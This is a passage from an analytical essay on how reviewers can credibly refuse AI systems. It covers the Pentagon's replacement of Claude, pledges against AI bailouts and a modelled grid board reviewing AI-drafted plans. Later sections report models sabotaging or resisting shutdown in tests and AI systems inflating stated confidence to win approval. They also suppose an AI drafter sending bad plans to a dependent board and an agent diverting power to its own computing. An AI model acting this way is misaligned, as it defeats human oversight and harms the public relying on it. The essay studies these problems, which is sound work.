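Accounts of the last stage differ. Michael said Maven had moved to other models months earlier. But *不配合「所有合法用途」 美國防部「完全停用」Anthropic Claude AI工具* (吳, 2026) reports that several people told the BBC the military was using Claude until early October, including in operations against Iran. Both accounts could be true if the remaining work was outside Maven. In any case, the Pentagon kept using Claude in a war for months after calling Anthropic a security risk.

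It is hard to tell how much worse off the military is without Claude. In March, an IT contractor called Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok gave inconsistent answers. By September, Michael said that Maven's users much preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. Michael had led the break with Anthropic, so he had reason to praise the replacements, but the models had also changed in those six months.

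Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home could replace four hours of work on government computers. The official mainly blamed the government system, which could not build agents or work inside an email inbox, so the comparison is weak evidence about the models.

Kahn pointed out that people who have learned where Claude tends to go wrong may keep checking for those errors while the new model makes different ones. Counting migrated systems would not measure this problem.

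The Pentagon may still face some limits. OpenAI said it had sought similar protections against domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and it amended its agreement after a public backlash. It is unclear how much the terms the Pentagon accepted differ in practice from the ones it refused.

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in a court brief. Anthropic therefore had to challenge the designations in two courts, which reached opposite results.

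| | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | August 27 | September 25, by two votes to one |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Designation | Struck down | Upheld |
| Did the government retaliate against Anthropic for its views? | Yes | No |
| Trump's ban across the government, and Hegseth's ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic | Blocked | Not part of the case |

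Judge Rita Lin, who decided the San Francisco case, did not believe the Pentagon feared sabotage. Officials had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and later discussed working with it on Mythos. She concluded that they wanted to make a public example of the company for criticizing the government.

The majority in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) gave much more weight to the military's judgment. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority found the designation reasonable after Anthropic refused to lift its limits, and worried that an overly constrained model might shut down during an important operation. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. At the hearing in May, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk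 finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, 2026).

The judges disagreed about the government's motives, but both rulings can stand because they apply different laws. Under the two rulings, the Pentagon can exclude Anthropic from its own sensitive purchases, while contractors can still use Claude for unrelated work.

Neither court ordered the Pentagon to keep using Claude. When Lin first blocked the designation in March, her order expressly left the Pentagon free to change suppliers, and the Pentagon continued to do so. It could therefore have refused Anthropic's terms without imposing the wider punishment.

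The dispute was still open in November, as Anthropic had asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (Frazier, 2026) criticizes the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words suggest that the law was meant for other kinds of threat. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

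### A refusal that held

The Pentagon could carry out its refusal because it had other suppliers, time to move, and leaders whom staff were afraid to ignore. The supply-chain designation helped less. Anthropic estimated that the government's measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue, but hurting the supplier did not make it easier for the military to work without Claude.

The Pentagon's threat to refuse failed because Anthropic, unlike the proposer in the approval example, did not give way. The Pentagon then had to refuse and accept the downsides. Anthropic may have doubted the threat, or it may have believed it and preferred to lose the contract. Amodei had said publicly that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

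The removal may make the Pentagon's next threat more believable, because other suppliers now know that the Pentagon will give up a popular model during a war. They also know that the Pentagon needed seven months and had three other companies ready to help, and that a court struck down part of the punishment.

The removal shows that the Pentagon meant what it said, whether or not it was right to refuse. A reviewer can likewise mean what it says whether its decision is good or bad. The Pentagon thought Anthropic's limits could put troops at risk, while a group of former defense and national security officials called the use of this label against an American company a dangerous precedent.

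Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and objected to the conditions attached to them, so the Pentagon was not rejecting a bad plan. A reviewer who finds a dangerous error in an AI-drafted plan has a different problem, especially if every available model would draft much the same plan.

The Pentagon also never tried to do without AI. Suppose the best model's help is worth 100 to the military, the second-best model's is worth 90, and the switch itself causes a loss of 15. The military then loses 25 if it replaces the best model with the second-best, and 100 if it gives up AI. If it comes to rely on AI twice as much, the models are worth 200 and 180. With the same loss from switching, it loses 35 if it replaces the best model and 200 if it gives up AI.

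Michael called it a mistake to have relied on a single model, and the Pentagon now wants several. That should make it easier to drop any one of them, but not to work without any. In March, some staff who had lost Claude went back to searching large data sets by hand in Excel. The Pentagon avoided this for most of Claude's work by keeping the model until another was ready.

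## Pledges not to bail out AI companies

In 2025 and 2026, Democrats in Congress and an adviser to President Trump ruled out using public money to rescue AI companies. The proposer would be an AI company or one of its lenders asking for help, and the reviewers would be Congress, the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. Unlike the Pentagon, which had to give up a tool its staff used every day, the people making these promises gave up nothing, because no big AI company was about to fail.

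The argument over bailing out AI companies began in November 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested a federal "backstop" for investment in AI infrastructure. With a backstop such as a loan guarantee, taxpayers cover part of the loss if the borrower cannot pay. Friar withdrew the remark after a public outcry, according to *No Bailouts for Big Tech Billionaires*, a 2026 report by the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies.

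David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, said on November 6 that there would be "no federal bailout for AI" (ProgramBusiness' *Trump AI Czar David Sacks Rejects Idea Of Federal Bailout* (2025)). Asianet Newsable reported that he wrote that the country had at least five major developers of advanced models and that others would replace any that failed. Less than three weeks later, he wrote that AI-related investment accounted for half of economic growth, that a reversal would risk a recession, and that "We can't afford to go backwards."

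Sacks could consistently believe both things, since the first post was about one company failing and the second was about the whole industry shrinking. But the reason for refusing to rescue one developer disappears if all five are in trouble, as it does in the models where banks fail together.

Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez also opposed a bailout that month, Common Dreams reported. In October 2026, 13 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and Maxine Waters introduced a resolution against one. In *No AI company is too big to fail* (2026), Senator Adam Schiff wrote that there would be no taxpayer-funded bailout even if the tech sector collapsed. He also planned a Senate resolution, according to Political Wire's *Adam Schiff Plans No-AI-Bailouts Resolution* (2026). Outside Congress, the Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urged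 Democrats to reject public funds for the industry "under any circumstance".

| Who | Promise or demand | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Sacks, November 2025 | No federal bailout for AI | A social media post |
| Ocasio-Cortez, November 2025 | The government should not consider a bailout | A statement |
| Casar, Waters and 11 others, October 2026 | No special help for insolvent AI companies or for financial firms exposed to them | A nonbinding resolution |
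| Revolving Door Project, November 2026 | No public funds under any circumstance | A press release |
| Schiff, November 2026 | No taxpayer-funded bailout | An article and a planned resolution |
| Open Markets Institute, 2026 | Let failing AI companies go bankrupt and help workers and consumers instead | Policy recommendations |

No new law or spending limit backs any of these pledges. The House resolution will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

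### Who would actually decide

Even if the House adopted the resolution, officials could still approve a rescue without a vote in Congress. Manríquez (2026), in *‘Let Them Fail’*, points out that the Federal Reserve can make emergency loans with only the Treasury secretary's agreement. The Treasury secretary can also use the Exchange Stabilization Fund, a pool of money the Treasury controls, if the president approves.

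Since 2010, the Dodd-Frank Act has barred the Fed from using its emergency powers to rescue a single failing company, as it did with AIG. But the Fed can still set up lending programs open to many companies, and it used them widely in 2020. The law is therefore strictest when one AI company fails alone, which is also when refusing a bailout would probably do the least harm.

A Senate bill on cryptocurrency, the *No Bailout for Crypto Act*, suggests what a firmer promise would look like. It would bar the federal government from giving crypto companies financial help to avoid bankruptcy and bar the Fed from making them emergency loans. But the Fed could still make ordinary loans to banks, including any that had lost money on crypto. A later Congress could also repeal the law. Schiff recalls that members of both parties "reluctantly approved" the 2008 bailout in the middle of the crisis.

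Lenders can learn little from a pledge that lawmakers would sign whether or not they would keep it. Suppose 40% of lawmakers would refuse a rescue in a crisis and the rest would give in. If they all sign a pledge because voters like it, lenders should still put the chance that any given signer would refuse at 40%. Lenders also remember what governments have done. New Consensus argues that the rescues of 2008 and 2023 amount to an "implicit promise" to save companies from their own decisions.

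The pledges could still matter if politicians would lose votes by breaking them. *An AI Bailout Will Be a 'Which Side Are You On' Moment* (Hauser and Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argues that the Obama administration suffered for years because people thought it had rescued bankers and left everyone else to fend for themselves. Fear of similar anger would work like the extra penalty in the approval example, which stopped being enough once refusal was very costly.

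A politician could also keep the promise as worded and still help in less obvious ways. The Open Markets Institute separates overt bailouts, such as loans and guarantees, from covert ones, such as tax relief or permission for a merger that would normally be illegal. The AI Now Institute's *Reject the Bailout for AI Firms* counts federal investments in AI companies and tax credits for data centers as a bailout that has already started. That stretches the word, since most of this aid helps companies grow rather than saving them from collapse. But a government that owns shares in an AI company will lose money if it lets the company fail, so these investments make refusal a little more costly.

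### How much damage a crash could do

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on November 26, warned that the financing of AI was "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". In a circular deal, a chipmaker might invest in an AI developer that then spends the money on the chipmaker's products. If the developer fails, the chipmaker loses both its investment and a customer.

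Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) gives the Bank of England's main estimates. The hyperscalers, the giant companies that run most cloud computing, were on course to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than double the 2025 amount. Their total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceeded $4 trillion. Some of these commitments are guarantees to separate companies set up to own data centers, so outsiders can't easily see who would bear a loss.

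The $4 trillion is not a forecast of losses. Many hyperscalers have large profits from older businesses and could pay much of their debt even if AI disappointed. Smaller data-center companies are more fragile. Schiff describes them borrowing billions against their chips, buildings and the rent they expect to collect. Banks, insurers, pension funds and private credit funds (investment funds that lend directly to companies) have helped finance the boom.

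A crash would also hurt people who had never lent to an AI company. Casar (2026) says in the House resolution that ten or fewer AI-related companies are together worth more than $27 trillion, over 80% of a year's economic output. About 60% of Americans own shares. If those companies lost a third of their value, shareholders would be $9 trillion poorer, and many would spend less.

Investors experienced this on a small scale in November 2026, when companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in value in a week. Prices partly recovered, and the Bank found limited damage to other markets. This is some evidence that AI shares can fall sharply without causing a panic. But shareholders can lose money without defaulting on anybody, so the fall does not show what would happen if a large AI borrower stopped paying its debts.

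### Why an AI company is not a bank

The Open Markets Institute thinks AI companies could go through ordinary bankruptcy. That process is too slow for a bank, whose customers need their deposits, but AI developers don't hold deposits. They also employ relatively few people. Nvidia and Alphabet together have about 230,000 employees, fewer than General Motors had when the government rescued it.

This is a good argument against rescuing a single AI developer, but a weaker one if many lenders are in trouble. AIG was not a bank either, and officials rescued it because they feared what its failure would do to others. The Open Markets Institute accepts that an AI crash could strain insurers, pension funds and electricity companies. It wants a faster procedure for failing financial firms that would make creditors the owners at once, much as in a bail-in. Until that procedure exists and people trust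 it, the government might let an AI company fail and then rescue the insurer that had lent to it. Casar's resolution opposes that too, but the promise would be much harder to keep with the insurer's policyholders at risk.

The institute is least convincing when it doubts that generative AI has enough productive uses to justify a rescue. The Pentagon needed seven months to replace Claude, and the Bank of England warns that financial firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and suppliers. Refusing a rescue would therefore harm users who lost access to the models, as well as investors.

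### Saving the service but not the investors

A government can keep an AI model running without protecting the people who financed the company. Suppose an AI company owes its lenders $50 billion and has these monthly income and costs:

| $ million a month | Before bankruptcy | In bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Payments from customers | 500 | 500 |
| Running existing models | −600 | −600 |
| Training new models | −1,500 | 0 |
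| Interest on old debts | −300 | 0 |
| Balance | −1,900 | −100 |

In bankruptcy, the company stops training new models and paying interest on its old debts, so it needs only $100 million a month to serve its customers. The government could lend it $1.2 billion to keep going for a year while a court looked for a buyer. If a buyer then paid $15 billion for the business, the government would get its $1.2 billion back first. The original lenders would share the remaining $13.8 billion, about 28 cents for each dollar they were owed, and the shareholders would get nothing.

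Now suppose a sudden shutdown would do $80 billion of harm to hospitals, public agencies and businesses. If the government can prevent the shutdown only by repaying the lenders in full, it will be tempted to spend the $50 billion. If it can instead keep the service running for $1.2 billion, it can refuse the lenders and still avoid that harm. But the lenders would still lose about $36 billion, and if some of them failed as a result, the government could face a second request for help.

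American bankruptcy law already allows part of this. Under Chapter 11, a company can keep operating while the court stops its creditors from collecting, and new lenders can get priority over old ones. But the managers are supposed to preserve value for the creditors. If closing a cheap service for hospitals would bring the creditors more money, Chapter 11 gives the hospitals little protection.

A special administration would give priority to the company's users. Britain has such procedures for energy and water companies. A court appoints an administrator whose main duty is to keep supplying customers. When the energy supplier Bulb failed in 2021, an administrator used government money to keep supplying its customers until a competitor took them over. The United States has no equivalent for AI companies, though its bankruptcy courts must consider the public interest when a railroad fails.

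The United States refused to rescue the investors in the railroad Penn Central but saved the service. In 1970 Congress rejected a bailout that President Nixon and the Federal Reserve supported, and the company went bankrupt. Congress then passed laws to save the useful parts of the railroad, and the publicly funded company Amtrak started running passenger trains in 1971. Taxpayers still paid for the trains, so refusing to rescue a company's investors does not always save the public much money.

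### What would have to be ready

Tracks and trains are still there after a railroad goes bankrupt, but a data center can cut off an AI company that stops paying. An administrator would therefore need several things in place before the failure:

- **Money.** The company could hold a reserve, or the government could arrange a loan in advance. The money would have to last until users had switched to another model or a buyer had taken over.
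- **Computers.** Data centers would have to keep serving the company during bankruptcy. The plan would also have to work if the owner of the data center failed at the same time.
- **Staff.** Engineers and security specialists could quickly find jobs elsewhere, so the administrator would need a way to pay them to stay.
- **The model.** The administrator would need the legal right to run the model and a way to protect its weights from theft. Monitoring for misuse would have to continue, and somebody would have to check that the buyer was fit to own the model.
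- **Users.** Officials would need to know which users could least afford an interruption and whether they had tested a replacement.

Large banks already prepare living wills along these lines. For AI companies, the hardest part may be finding a buyer. The Open Markets Institute wants regulators to stop the technology giants from buying OpenAI, Anthropic or smaller cloud companies cheaply after a crash. This would protect competition but also rule out the companies best able to take over the models quickly. The institute would instead treat cloud computing as a public utility, which would take far longer to set up than a sale over a weekend.

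The wording of the pledges could also make them hard to keep. Casar's resolution opposes special assistance for the "sustainment" of an insolvent AI company's business, but it also says bankruptcy should support workers and consumers. It is unclear whether a loan to keep a hospital's model running for three months would break that promise. The Revolving Door Project's version seems to forbid the loan. A government that had made such a broad pledge might have to break it to protect patients, and lenders might then expect to be rescued too. A promise to pay nothing to shareholders and existing lenders would be easier to keep.

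Protecting users also creates some moral hazard, because a hospital that expects the government to keep its model running has less reason to pay for a backup. The government could offer this protection only to users who had tested a replacement. But if a hospital had skipped the test and could not treat its patients without the model, the government would be tempted to help it anyway.

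## Can a reviewer of AI-drafted plans bind itself?

A hypothetical board approves the yearly operating plans of a regional power grid. An AI system drafts the plans, which set when each power station runs, how much power each line carries and when crews take equipment out of service for repairs. A bad plan skips repairs and runs lines close to their limits, which saves money in the first year and causes failures later. The system's developer earns a share of the first year's savings, so it earns more from a bad plan.

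As in the approval example, the board gets 10 from a good plan and −20 from a bad one, while the proposer gets 3 from a good plan, 8 from a bad one and 0 from a refusal. Only the cost of refusal changes. In year one, experienced planners can still draft a replacement by hand. Over the next three years, some retire, others change jobs, and nobody updates the manual procedures.

| Year | Cost of refusal | Board's response to a bad plan | Plan the AI system sends | Board gets |
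|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Refuse | Good | 10 |
| 2 | 12 | Refuse | Good | 10 |
| 3 | 19 | Refuse | Good | 10 |
| 4 | 26 | Approve | Bad | −20 |

We assume for now that the system drafts whichever plan has the highest payoff, given how the board will respond. The board's results are equally good in each of the first three years, so the board can't use them to foresee the danger in year four. The only sign of it is that the gap between the cost of refusal and the cost of a bad plan, which is 20, shrinks from 15 to 8 to 1. The board would have to measure what a refusal would cost to see this.

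In year four the board still has every legal power it had in year one. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes this situation, in which an organization keeps the authority to switch a system off but has no workable alternative to it. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, includes the economic cost of intervening among the factors that determine whether an intervention is feasible.

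A patient board might still refuse in year four to protect its reputation. But that motive fails if everyone expects dependence to keep growing, so the board needs a firmer way to bind itself.

### Making approval costly

The simplest device is a penalty for approving a bad plan. In year four, approving costs the board 20 and refusing costs 26, so any penalty above 6 makes refusal the better choice. If the cost of refusal keeps rising by 7 a year, the penalty has to exceed 13 in year five and 20 in year six. A fixed penalty of 10 would therefore be enough in year four but too small from year five on.

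A penalty equal to the cost of refusal would always be large enough. But the board would gain by reporting a low cost, so someone else would have to measure that cost. Courts may also decline to enforce very large penalties. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) models how large a penalty courts will uphold in contracts meant to keep human control of AI effective, and treats that ceiling as the main limit on such contracts. If the ceiling were 10, a contract could bind the board in year four but not in year five.

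Someone also has to impose the penalty. A minister who depends on the same grid will probably be relieved that the board avoided a blackout, and may waive the penalty or promise beforehand to do so. The enforcer should therefore be someone the blackout would not have affected, such as a foreign insurer that holds a deposit from the board.

A penalty that applies only to plans the board knew were bad also gives members a reason not to look closely. If it applies to every plan that turns out badly, they may refuse sound plans to protect themselves. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, compare this with a surgeon who keeps the death rate down by turning away the sickest patients. They would judge decision-makers on whether they disclosed the evidence and answered warnings in writing, whatever the outcome. That is fairer to the board, but a board could write good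 answers to every warning and still approve the plan.

An escape clause works much like a penalty if the board loses something by using it. Suppose the board may approve a bad plan in an emergency only if it publishes its reasons and the chair resigns. If the board loses 10 by doing this, it will refuse until the cost of refusal passes 30, in year five. The clause is easier to enforce than a fine because the resignation is part of the procedure, so nobody has to prosecute.

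As on the flood plain, the clause should depend on something the proposer cannot cause, such as a severe storm. Suppose the board has kept the normal cost of refusal down to 12, and a storm raises it to 42. Approving a bad plan under the clause costs 30, so the board uses the clause. A system that forecasts the weather could still exploit the clause by submitting bad plans just before storms. The clause would be safer if it covered only plans submitted before anyone could forecast the storm.

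### Giving someone else the power to refuse

The board could hand the decision to an inspector who cares less about local blackouts. If the inspector counts only 60% of the harm from refusal, a refusal in year four feels like a loss of 15.6, which is less than the 20 from a bad plan, so the inspector refuses. The inspector still refuses in year five, when the figure is 19.8, but not in year six, when it reaches 24.

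The government would still bear the full 26 in year four, so it would gain 6 by overruling the inspector. The arrangement holds only if overruling also causes the government a loss greater than 6. An independent inspector moves the problem to whoever can dismiss or overrule them, as with the third party in Schelling's house sale.

Rosenbacke and colleagues focus on this weakness. They propose putting supervisors inside AI companies with the authority to stop certain actions, such as starting a very large training run or letting agents work outside a closed test environment. They judge a supervisor's independence by who can fire the supervisor and who pays the pension. Under their proposal, the chief executive could not dismiss the supervisors, and a pooled fund would pay them so that no company paid its own. Unresolved concerns would go to the company's board and then to an outside body,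 with a time limit at each step.

The grid's inspector could meet that test with a fixed term and a salary funded by a levy on electricity customers. However, Rosenbacke and colleagues admit that a supervisory contract is least binding when it is most needed, because a company facing a stop to years of work can withdraw from the contract or move the work abroad. They therefore think lasting supervision needs legislation.

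People may also fail to use a power to refuse even when refusing would do little harm. In *The Law of Stop*, a study of how law lets people halt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) cites a finding from aviation. The rules often require pilots to abandon a landing and try again if they approach the runway too fast or too high, but pilots do so in only about 3% of these unstable approaches. A second attempt does far less harm than a crash, so time inconsistency doesn't explain this well. Pilots may simply have learned that most such landings end safely. A board that approves several risky plans without a blackout could likewise conclude that such plans usually turn out fine.

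For this reason Rosenbacke and colleagues want every organization with a power to stop AI to say whether anyone has used or tested that power. They prefer to count how many decisions changed after somebody objected rather than the number of stops, since a large number of stops may only mean that the work reaching the supervisor is poor. The approval example supports them, because a reviewer whose threat to refuse works perfectly never has to refuse. Three of the four authors work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they have some stake in the idea.

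Giving more people the power to refuse also gives impostors more chances to forge a refusal. Perez describes an AI agent that shut itself down and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed their display name to match the owner's. A forged refusal on a winter night could cause the blackout the board was trying to avoid, so the grid's operators would need a way to verify each order.

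### Paying to keep refusal affordable

Penalties and inspectors leave the cost of refusal at 26 and are meant to make someone accept it. The board could instead keep the cost down. Suppose it spends 4 a year on spare planners, or on a second company that can draft plans, and this keeps the cost of refusal from rising above 12. Refusal then stays credible in year four, and the board gets a good plan worth 10, minus the 4 it has spent.

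| Board gets | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without spare planners | 10 | 10 | 10 | −20 | 10 |
| With spare planners | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 24 |

The planners are worth having over four years, but members who leave after year three get 30 by cutting them and 18 by keeping them. During those three years the cut seems harmless, because the AI system sends good plans with or without them. The board's problem is now committing to fund the planners, rather than committing to refuse bad plans.

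The commitment problem is easier to solve at the budget stage. Forbidding the staff cut in year one makes the board spend 4, while forbidding a bad plan in year four makes the region lose 26. The regulator is also less likely to give way on the cut, because making a utility keep its staff doesn't cause blackouts.

A long contract with a second drafter could protect the budget too, but the two sides might agree to end it. Suppose the contract has three years left, and the drafter charges 4 a year and makes a yearly profit of 1. The drafter would accept anything above 3 to cancel, and the board would save 12. Any payment between 3 and 12 would leave both better off, but whoever needs the backup in year four would be worse off. The contract should require the regulator's consent to any cancellation.

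The money must also pay for people who can do the work. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for firms that rely on AI, argues that a fallback "that is documented but not resourced is not a control". It calls a manual process fictional if the firm has let the necessary skills disappear. The remedy is to staff the manual process and use it often enough that it keeps working.

The planners should draft the real plan themselves from time to time, because checking the AI system's drafts would not give them enough practice. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), overseeing an automated system weakens the abilities that the overseer needs, especially for rare events. The same paper describes tools that make people record their own judgment before they see the system's recommendation. Board members could likewise record their views on the main features of each plan before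 they read the draft, which would make them less likely to defer to it because it is polished.

The board would also learn from regular drills how much a refusal costs, though a drill on a mild spring day may be misleading. If replacing the AI system's plan costs 12 in April and 26 in January, the board can refuse only in April, and the AI system can send its bad plan in winter.

### A plan that takes effect after a refusal

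The board can also make refusal less harmful by approving a default plan in advance, which takes effect whenever it refuses a new one. The default plan would do for the grid roughly what a living will is supposed to do for a bank. It might use more fuel than necessary and leave wide safety margins, but people would have tested it.

Such a default plan goes out of date as demand and equipment change. Suppose relying on it costs 9 in the first year and 4 more for each year that nobody updates it. The cost reaches 17 in the third year and 21 in the fourth, when the board would rather approve a bad plan than rely on the default, so someone has to update the default before then.

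The AI system that drafts the main plan should not also draft the default, because it could repeat the same mistake in both. And if its training rewards it for getting plans approved, a poor default would help it, just as one helped Romer and Rosenthal's school official.

Some engineers propose a stricter default, in which AI chips stop working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically renews their authorization. Perez points out that this reverses the usual arrangement, in which a system runs until somebody stops it. Someone would have to decide to keep the system running, so it could not continue through inattention alone. But if the grid loses 26 when the authorization lapses, the board will renew it for the same reason it approves a bad plan.

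Stopping the AI system also may not undo the damage. In a scenario Perez uses, an AI agent managing electricity diverts power to its own computing and shuts down the desalination plants that supply most of a country's drinking water. People can halt the agent, but the plants need days to recover and nobody has another source of water, so the country would need stored water as well as an off switch.

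### Smaller decisions

The board might ask for its plan in ten equal parts, perhaps one for each district, so that it could refuse a single part. If both costs shrink in proportion, the board still approves a bad part, because approving it costs 2 and refusing it costs 2.6.

Splitting helps if the grid can cover a small gap unusually cheaply. Suppose reserve power stations can replace a refused part for 0.5. The board will then refuse a bad part as long as reserves remain. But if the reserves can cover only two parts, an AI system that makes all ten parts bad still gets eight approved, which brings the proposer 6.4, compared with 3 for ten good parts. The reserves would have to cover at least seven parts before ten good ones brought the proposer more.

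Small parts are more useful when the problem is an isolated mistake, because the board can refuse one district's plan and approve the rest. They also help if the parts arrive one after another and the reserves recover in between. A board that reviews a plan each week could refuse this week's and be ready to refuse again next week.

### Does an AI system respond to refusal?

So far the AI system has sent a good plan whenever it expected the board to refuse a bad one. Training could produce this behavior. If a developer rewards the system only for approved plans, the system should produce fewer plans of the kind that boards refuse.

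But a system that learns only from past decisions can't learn from a threat that is never carried out. It needs examples of bad plans that a board refused, whereas a human proposer can read a new law and change course the same day. Each real refusal harms the public in some way, so developers should preferably supply the examples in simulations. The delay before retraining can also help the board. A system trained on the board's decisions in years one to three might go on drafting good plans in year four, until the developer retrains it on newer decisions.

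The board's second option is to influence the developer, which it can do without refusing anything. The developer can read the board's budget, notice that the planners have left, and decide how much effort to put into making the plans safe. A bad plan brings the proposer 5 more than a good one, so if the developer had to pay more than 5 for each plan that turned out to be bad, it would prefer good plans. Collecting that money does not cause a blackout, so this threat is easier to carry out in year four than a refusal.

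Such liability requires someone to prove that the plan was bad, and it fails if the damages bankrupt the developer or the developer can threaten to withdraw the system. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argues that AI companies should remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they comply with every AI regulation. Mowshowitz agrees in a generally critical commentary, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), but thinks that liability alone is not enough.

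A capable AI system might also be able to predict from published budgets and staff lists that the board will not refuse in year four. Evidence that AI systems act on such forecasts comes mostly from shutdown experiments. Perez reports that some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of test runs to finish a task. In a benchmark of more realistic and harmless situations, models resisted shutdown about 16% of the time. Perez warns that these tests are artificial and do not show how common the behavior is in normal use.

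### Responding by hiding the problem

The system may also respond to the threat of refusal without drafting a better plan. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, studied AI systems that state how confident they are before they act. The reviewer approves an action if the stated confidence is high enough. The system's reward has two parts, one for stating its confidence accurately and one for getting approval to act:

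w_C × S(r, p) + w_A × q(r) × R

Here r is the stated confidence, p is the true chance of success, S is a score for accuracy, q(r) is the chance of approval and R is the value of the task. The weights w_C and w_A set how much accuracy and approval matter. In the main case, S falls by the square of the gap between r and p.

Suppose the grid board approves any plan with a stated confidence of at least 90%, the weight on accuracy is 1, and approval is worth 0.1. If a plan has a 70% chance of working, claiming 90% lowers the system's accuracy score by 0.2², or 0.04, but gains it 0.1 from approval. The system gets a higher reward by exaggerating, so the threat of refusal changes the stated confidence but not the plan. The same is true of every plan whose real chance of working is between about 58% and 90%.

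A gentler rule would not solve this. If the chance of approval equals the stated confidence, then with these weights the best report is 5 percentage points too high for any plan with less than a 95% chance of working. Lovén and colleagues show that, under their assumptions, a sharp threshold is the best rule for the reviewer, even though it produces exaggeration. Halving an exaggeration quadruples the number of past cases needed to detect it, so small ones are hard to spot. At 5 points the board would need hundreds of outcomes, so it would learn very little from yearly plans.

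They tested the theory by generating several answers from a language model and keeping the one that scored best under rewards of this kind. The results supported all five predictions and held for two more model families. This is good evidence about what such rewards select for, but weaker evidence about any particular planning system, because its developer may reward something else.

Lovén and colleagues suggest two remedies, commitment and a separation of roles, both of which reduce the system's freedom to act without approval. The grid could separate the roles by having one system draft the plan and another, which gains nothing from approval, estimate the chance that the plan will work.

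The chance that the board refuses a bad plan depends on both its ability to detect bad plans and its willingness to refuse them. Suppose it detects 80% of bad plans and would refuse 75% of those. It would then refuse 60% of all bad plans, just below the 62.5% (5/8) at which a proposer switches to good plans. Either better inspection or a firmer promise could raise the rate to that level.

### If the threat changes nothing

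Some bad plans will be mistakes that no threat can prevent. Suppose one plan in ten turns out bad even when the AI system tries to write a good one. The table shows what the board gets on average in year four. "Exploits" means the system sends a bad plan whenever the board would approve it.

| | AI system exploits a weak board | AI system always aims at a good plan |
|---|---|---|
| No commitment, cost of refusal 26 | −20 | 7 |
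| Unbreakable promise to refuse, cost 26 | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Spare planners, cost 12 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Both remedies leave the board slightly worse off if the system ignores the threat, but far better off than doing nothing if the system exploits a weak board. The board will rarely know which kind of system it has. On these numbers, the unbreakable promise is worthwhile if the chance that the system exploits a weak board is above about 2%, and the spare planners are worthwhile if it is above about 12%.

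The promise looks cheaper, but the board may be unable to make one that nobody can break. Honest mistakes also cost more as dependence grows. If the cost of refusal keeps rising by 7 a year, the planners are the better choice from year eight, even if the promise is perfect. They would also be useful if the AI system broke down altogether, a benefit the table leaves out.

The threat would be even weaker against an AI system that did not need the board's approval. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry*, models a bargain between people and AI systems over a fixed stock of resources. An AI that cares nothing for people will share resources only to the extent that it depends on them or they can impose costs on it. Suppose people cannot impose costs on it and need 40% of the resources to be as well off as they were before AI. If the AI can produce half as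 much without people as with them, both sides can still gain from a deal. If it can produce 70% as much, it will give up at most 30% of the resources, and people will end up worse off than before.

Mohseni also stresses that failed bargaining can leave humanity worse off than it was before AI. The grid in year four is a mild example, since a refusal then leaves it with neither the AI system's plan nor the planners it used to have. The rest of the model fits the grid much less well, because it treats humanity and AI as two parties with separate goals, whereas an ordinary planning system still needs people to run it and pay for it.

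### Many boards and one model

Suppose that 50 grid boards use the same AI model, and its developer trains it on all their decisions. If the model drafts the same way for every board, the chance of refusal that matters is the average across all 50. One strict board raises this average by only 2 percentage points. At least 32 boards would have to refuse bad plans before the average passed 5/8.

A strict board would therefore bear the burden of its own refusals while the other 49 shared the benefit, so each board has a reason to leave refusing to the others. If the model can tell the boards apart, a strict board does benefit from its strictness, but the weak boards keep getting bad plans.

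A shared model also raises the cost of refusal. A board that refuses alone may be able to buy power from its neighbors, which might keep its cost at 12. If the same flaw appears in every plan, the neighbors have no power to spare, and the cost might be 26 for each board. A board that had tested its fallback alone would expect to be able to refuse and then find that it could not. Joint drills would give a more realistic estimate of that cost, and using different models in neighboring regions would make all the plans less likely to fail together.

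### Refusing before anyone depends on the system

Refusing a system is usually easiest before people rely on it. The US government stopped a new AI model at about that stage in June 2026. Three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public, the Commerce Department ordered the company to bar all foreign nationals from it and from a less restricted version, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. According to Perez, the government cited a way around the safeguards that Anthropic considered narrow and already known. Full access returned on July 1, after Anthropic trained a filter to block that method.

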